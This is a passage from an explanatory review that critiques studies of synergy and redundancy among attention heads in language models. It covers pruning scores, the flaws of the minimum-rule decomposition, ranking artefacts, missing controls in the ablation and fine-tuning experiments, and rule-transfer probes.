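The value for GPT-2 fits this explanation too. One of the three heads had a lower entropy than the others. If the other two each give a unique reading for every question, all the joint entropies equal 6.215, and $\Delta$ is minus the entropy of the remaining head. An entropy of 5.403 would produce the published score exactly, and the lowest pairwise mutual information in that layer was about 5.4. A shuffle test would show how much of the redundancy is real.

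Bouchaffra also used the entropies to decide which heads to remove. Each head's importance was its entropy plus half the sum of its mutual information with the other heads in its layer. Removing the least important 20% of GPT-2's heads raised its perplexity on GSM8K from 28.4 to 33.4 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text). Removing a random 20% raised it to about 38.0. When less than about 12% of heads were removed, random removal sometimes did better.

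This result is useful for pruning, but it does not show that the removed heads were redundant. The importance score has no term for triples, and a head scores higher when it shares information with other heads. The method probably removes heads whose attention hardly changes from one question to the next. In TinyLlama, the highest-scoring heads were in layers 8 to 16 of 22, so the middle layers also stand out on a score that does not measure synergy.

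### Why the results cannot be combined

The three studies of attention heads use "synergy" and "redundancy" for different relationships. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, an ablation study of ten GPT-2 heads that split the effects of pairs of heads on the indirect-object task, also uses the terms differently.

| Study | State of a unit | Target | Groups | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
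| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Norm of a head's or expert's output at each token | The pair's own next state | Pairs from all layers | 60 prompts, 100 tokens each |
| Zhang and colleagues | Norm of a head's output at each token | The pair's own next state | Pairs from all layers | 10 mathematics questions |
| Bouchaffra | Positions that receive the most attention | None | Triples within a layer | 500 mathematics questions |
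| *The Representational Limit* | Intact or ablated | Logit difference between two names | Pairs from a ten-head circuit | Indirect-object prompts |

Bouchaffra took the triples in GPT-2 and BERT only from the first layer, where Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also report redundancy. So the two studies could both be right, even if there were no sampling problem.

Comparing heads within one layer may also miss the pairs most likely to be synergistic. In the ablation study, heads with the same role tended to replace each other, while synergistic pairs combined heads with different roles. Heads with different roles are often in different layers, because one produces output that another uses later.

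None of the four studies measures information about a property of the input. The first two, for example, would find no synergy between two heads whose XOR encodes "this sentence contains a negation" if the heads' states changed unpredictably from token to token.

### Independent heads can score as synergistic

A more serious problem is that the score for synergy can be high for two heads that have nothing to do with each other. Zhang and colleagues write out the calculation, which extends the minimum rule to two points in time. The information that several sources $\alpha$ share about several targets $\beta$ is

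$$I_\cap(\alpha\to\beta)=\min_{A\in\alpha,\;B\in\beta} I\big(X_t^A;X_{t+1}^B\big).$$

Each source or target is either a single head or both heads together. Adding and subtracting these minimums gives the 16 terms, much as in the decomposition for a single time step.

Take again the two unrelated units that each store a random bit and never change it, this time as attention heads. The past of the pair predicts the pair's future with 2 bits. Following the formula, the synergy score combines the minimums as follows:

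- It starts with the 2 bits that the pair carries about its joint future.
- It subtracts four values of 1 bit, for the cases with the pair on one side and a single head on the other.
- It adds two values of 1 bit, for the cases with the pair on one side and both heads separately on the other.
- It adds the 1 bit that each head carries about its own future.

The other minimums are zero, so the result is $2-4+2+2=2$ bits. The calculation assigns the entire 2 bits to synergy, although neither head affects the other and an observer can follow each one separately. (It keeps the total correct by making some of the other 16 terms negative.)

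| Behaviour of two heads | Synergy score | Redundancy score |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own independent bit | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Both keep the same bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Only the XOR of their states persists | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Two independent heads score twice as high as the pair with a true compound code. Real norms are continuous, but they give the same result because the formula uses only mutual information. If two heads are independent and each head's norm carries 0.2 bits of information about its own next value, their synergy score is 0.4 bits. This also applies to Gaussian variables, for which Riedl and Rosas call the minimum rule canonical.

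It is slightly unclear which rule Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used. They give Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy in their methods section, but Riedl and Rosas describe the calculation as the minimum rule, and Rosas is an author of both papers. Both definitions can misclassify independent information as synergy, as the example of the two visual neurons showed.

The "synergistic core" may therefore consist of heads whose activity is steady over time but independent of other heads' activity. The "redundant periphery" would consist of heads whose activity rises and falls together. The layers would still differ, but the difference would be in specialisation, as in the second phase that Tax and colleagues observed.

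A simple control could distinguish these possibilities by pairing each head's series from one response with its partner's series from a different response. This preserves how well each head predicts itself but breaks any connection between the two. If the synergy scores barely change, they do not measure joint coding. Neither study reports such a control.

### Ranks, norms and averages

The ranking makes the result of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues harder to interpret. They describe middle layers as dominated by synergistic processing, but a rank only compares heads with each other. Consider three heads, with rank 3 for the highest score:

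| Head | Synergy | Redundancy | Synergy rank | Redundancy rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 bits | 0.10 bits | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| B | 0.02 bits | 0.20 bits | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 bits | 0.30 bits | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Head A has the highest difference, even though its redundancy is more than three times its synergy. The differences always average zero, so some heads will appear synergistic in any model. Zhang and colleagues subtract the scores themselves, so a positive value in their study means that a head has more synergy than redundancy, as the minimum rule defines them.

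Averaging over partners favours heads that have a little synergy with many others. In a model with 1,000 heads, a head that shares 1 bit of synergy with one partner and none with the rest averages 0.001 bits. A head that shares 0.01 bits with every partner has an average ten times higher. If heads work together in small circuits, the most important combinations could barely affect this average.

Averaging over tokens has a similar effect. Two heads might combine their information only at the token that gives the answer to a problem, which would be one token in a response of 100. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recognise this and, as a next step, propose pointwise measures, which could show where in a response the synergy occurs. Riedl and Rosas point out that the pairwise design also misses any synergy that requires three or more heads.

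More basically, the norm discards what a head writes. A name mover could write "Anna" on some inputs and "Tom" on others, always with the same strength. Its norm would never change, so the analysis would treat it as carrying no information. A study of norms can detect when heads are active, but not whether two heads jointly identify a name.

The norm also depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The formula above uses a head's output before the model multiplies it by the matrix that writes it to the residual stream. Changing the coordinates at that point, and reversing the change in the matrix, would leave the model's behaviour the same but could stretch some directions more than others, altering the series of norms. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification and suggest measures that take account of direction.

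### Ablating the highest-ranked heads

Both studies also tested whether their rankings identify heads that matter to the model's behavior. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ablated units one after another, starting with the highest synergy-redundancy rank. At each token, they measured the KL divergence between the intact and ablated models' predictions, giving both models the text that the intact model had generated. In all four models tested, ablating units in this order changed the predictions more than ablating them in random order.

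They then measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, after adding random noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads, the 25% most redundant heads or a random selection. Accuracy fell most with noise in the synergistic heads and least with noise in the redundant heads.

Zhang and colleagues found the same order on GSM8K by removing heads cumulatively. Accuracy fell fastest when they started with the heads highest in composition and slowest when they started with those highest in preservation, with random removal in between. They show this result for the instruction-tuned Gemma3-12B and report similar trends in the Qwen and Llama models.

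The experiments therefore provide fairly solid causal evidence that high-ranked heads tend to matter more than low-ranked ones, but they do not establish that synergy is the reason.

Alternatively, heads in the middle layers may matter more for some other reason. The high-ranked heads were concentrated in those layers, while the random ones came from the whole model, so the two groups also differed by layer. Zhang and colleagues excluded the first and last layers, which only partly solves the problem. A better control would remove the same number of heads from each layer in both conditions, choosing high-ranked heads in one and random heads in the other. If the difference disappeared, the ranking would add no information about a head's importance beyond what its layer already provides.

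Unique information alone could explain why ablating the high-ranked heads does more damage. If no other head does what a given head does, the model cannot replace it. To show that the high-ranked heads work in combination, researchers would need to measure the interaction effects between them and check that pairs with higher synergy scores interact more strongly.

Evidence about the importance of middle layers also conflicts. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies that removed or skipped middle layers with little loss of performance. They suggest that the tasks in those studies did not require a model to integrate information. Riedl and Rosas make the same argument and predict that middle layers become indispensable when a task does require integration. This is plausible, but testing it requires a comparison between tasks. Researchers could reasonably start by examining the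 ablation effects by category for the 60 prompts, which range from simple grammar to abstract reasoning.

### Rules that carry over to new words

Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about what the middle layers represent. They wrote sequences that followed the same rule in different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" (both ABBA). They trained a linear probe on one set of words to identify the rule from what each layer added to the residual stream, then tested it on the other set.

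The probe transferred best in the middle layers. In Qwen3-8B, the identity of the last visible word was harder to decode at about the same depth. The researchers conclude that these layers turn information about particular words into a more general representation of the relationship between them. When they subtracted each layer's contribution from the input of later layers, removing the middle layers' contributions changed the later layers' computations most.

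Unlike the synergy scores, these probes target a property of the input. But each probe reads a whole layer, so the rule could be in single heads, in several copies or only in a combination of heads. The rule and the high synergy scores appear at similar depths, but this doesn't show that the synergy encodes the rule. The researchers could test this by measuring how much information about the rule several heads carry together and how much each carries alone.

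### Fine-tuning part of a model

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tested whether training the high-ranked heads improves a model more than training other heads. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half or a random half. They ran each version five times under two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from worked solutions in the OpenMathInstruct-2 dataset. In reinforcement learning, it received rewards for its own attempts at problems from the MATH training set.

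After supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on MATH did not differ significantly between the three versions. After reinforcement learning, the version with the synergistic half did best. Its advantage, in units of the variation between runs (Hedges' $g$), was about 1.4 over the random half and about 5.0 over the redundant half.

The evidence from the comparison with the random half is weaker than the effect size suggests. With five runs per group, a $g$ of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 in a two-sided t-test. The researchers also chose the best of several late checkpoints in each run using the same benchmark on which they compared the groups. This inflates the accuracies somewhat, though it does not necessarily favour the synergistic heads, because all groups were treated alike. A comparison at a checkpoint chosen in advance would be more convincing.

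The difference from the redundant half is much larger partly because that version did so poorly. Training mainly the early and late layers may be unhelpful. As with the ablations, separating the effect of synergy from that of depth would require a control matched for layer.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two training methods to generalisation. They cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning helped models generalise while supervised fine-tuning encouraged memorisation, and they suggest that only generalisation depends on the synergistic core. But the two methods also used different training data, and the experiment did not measure memorisation. Finding a significant difference under one method but not the other also does not show that the methods differ significantly. The experiment shows only that, in one small model, reinforcement learning gave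 better results on MATH when it trained the half with the higher ranks.

Some later papers claim more than the study showed. *Consciousness as Uncommon Self-Knowledge* (2026) cites it as evidence that reinforcement learning increases synergy more than supervised fine-tuning does, but the study measured accuracy after training selected heads and did not measure whether training changed their synergy. Riedl and Rosas describe the synergistic core as causally necessary for abilities that require integration, which goes beyond the ablation results for the reasons above. No independent critique seems to have appeared by October 2026, and the closest work to a replication, by Zhang and colleagues, shares the original study's main assumptions.

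In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and much later suddenly begins to generalise. Riedl and Rosas expect redundancy to dominate during memorisation and synergy to rise abruptly when generalisation begins. They also predict that models trained to reason step by step should need less synergy for each token, because they can write intermediate results into the text. With the minimum rule, however, a rise in synergy during grokking could mean that units had become more independent. Tests of these predictions would therefore need a measure that separates unique information from synergy, and a target that belongs to the task.
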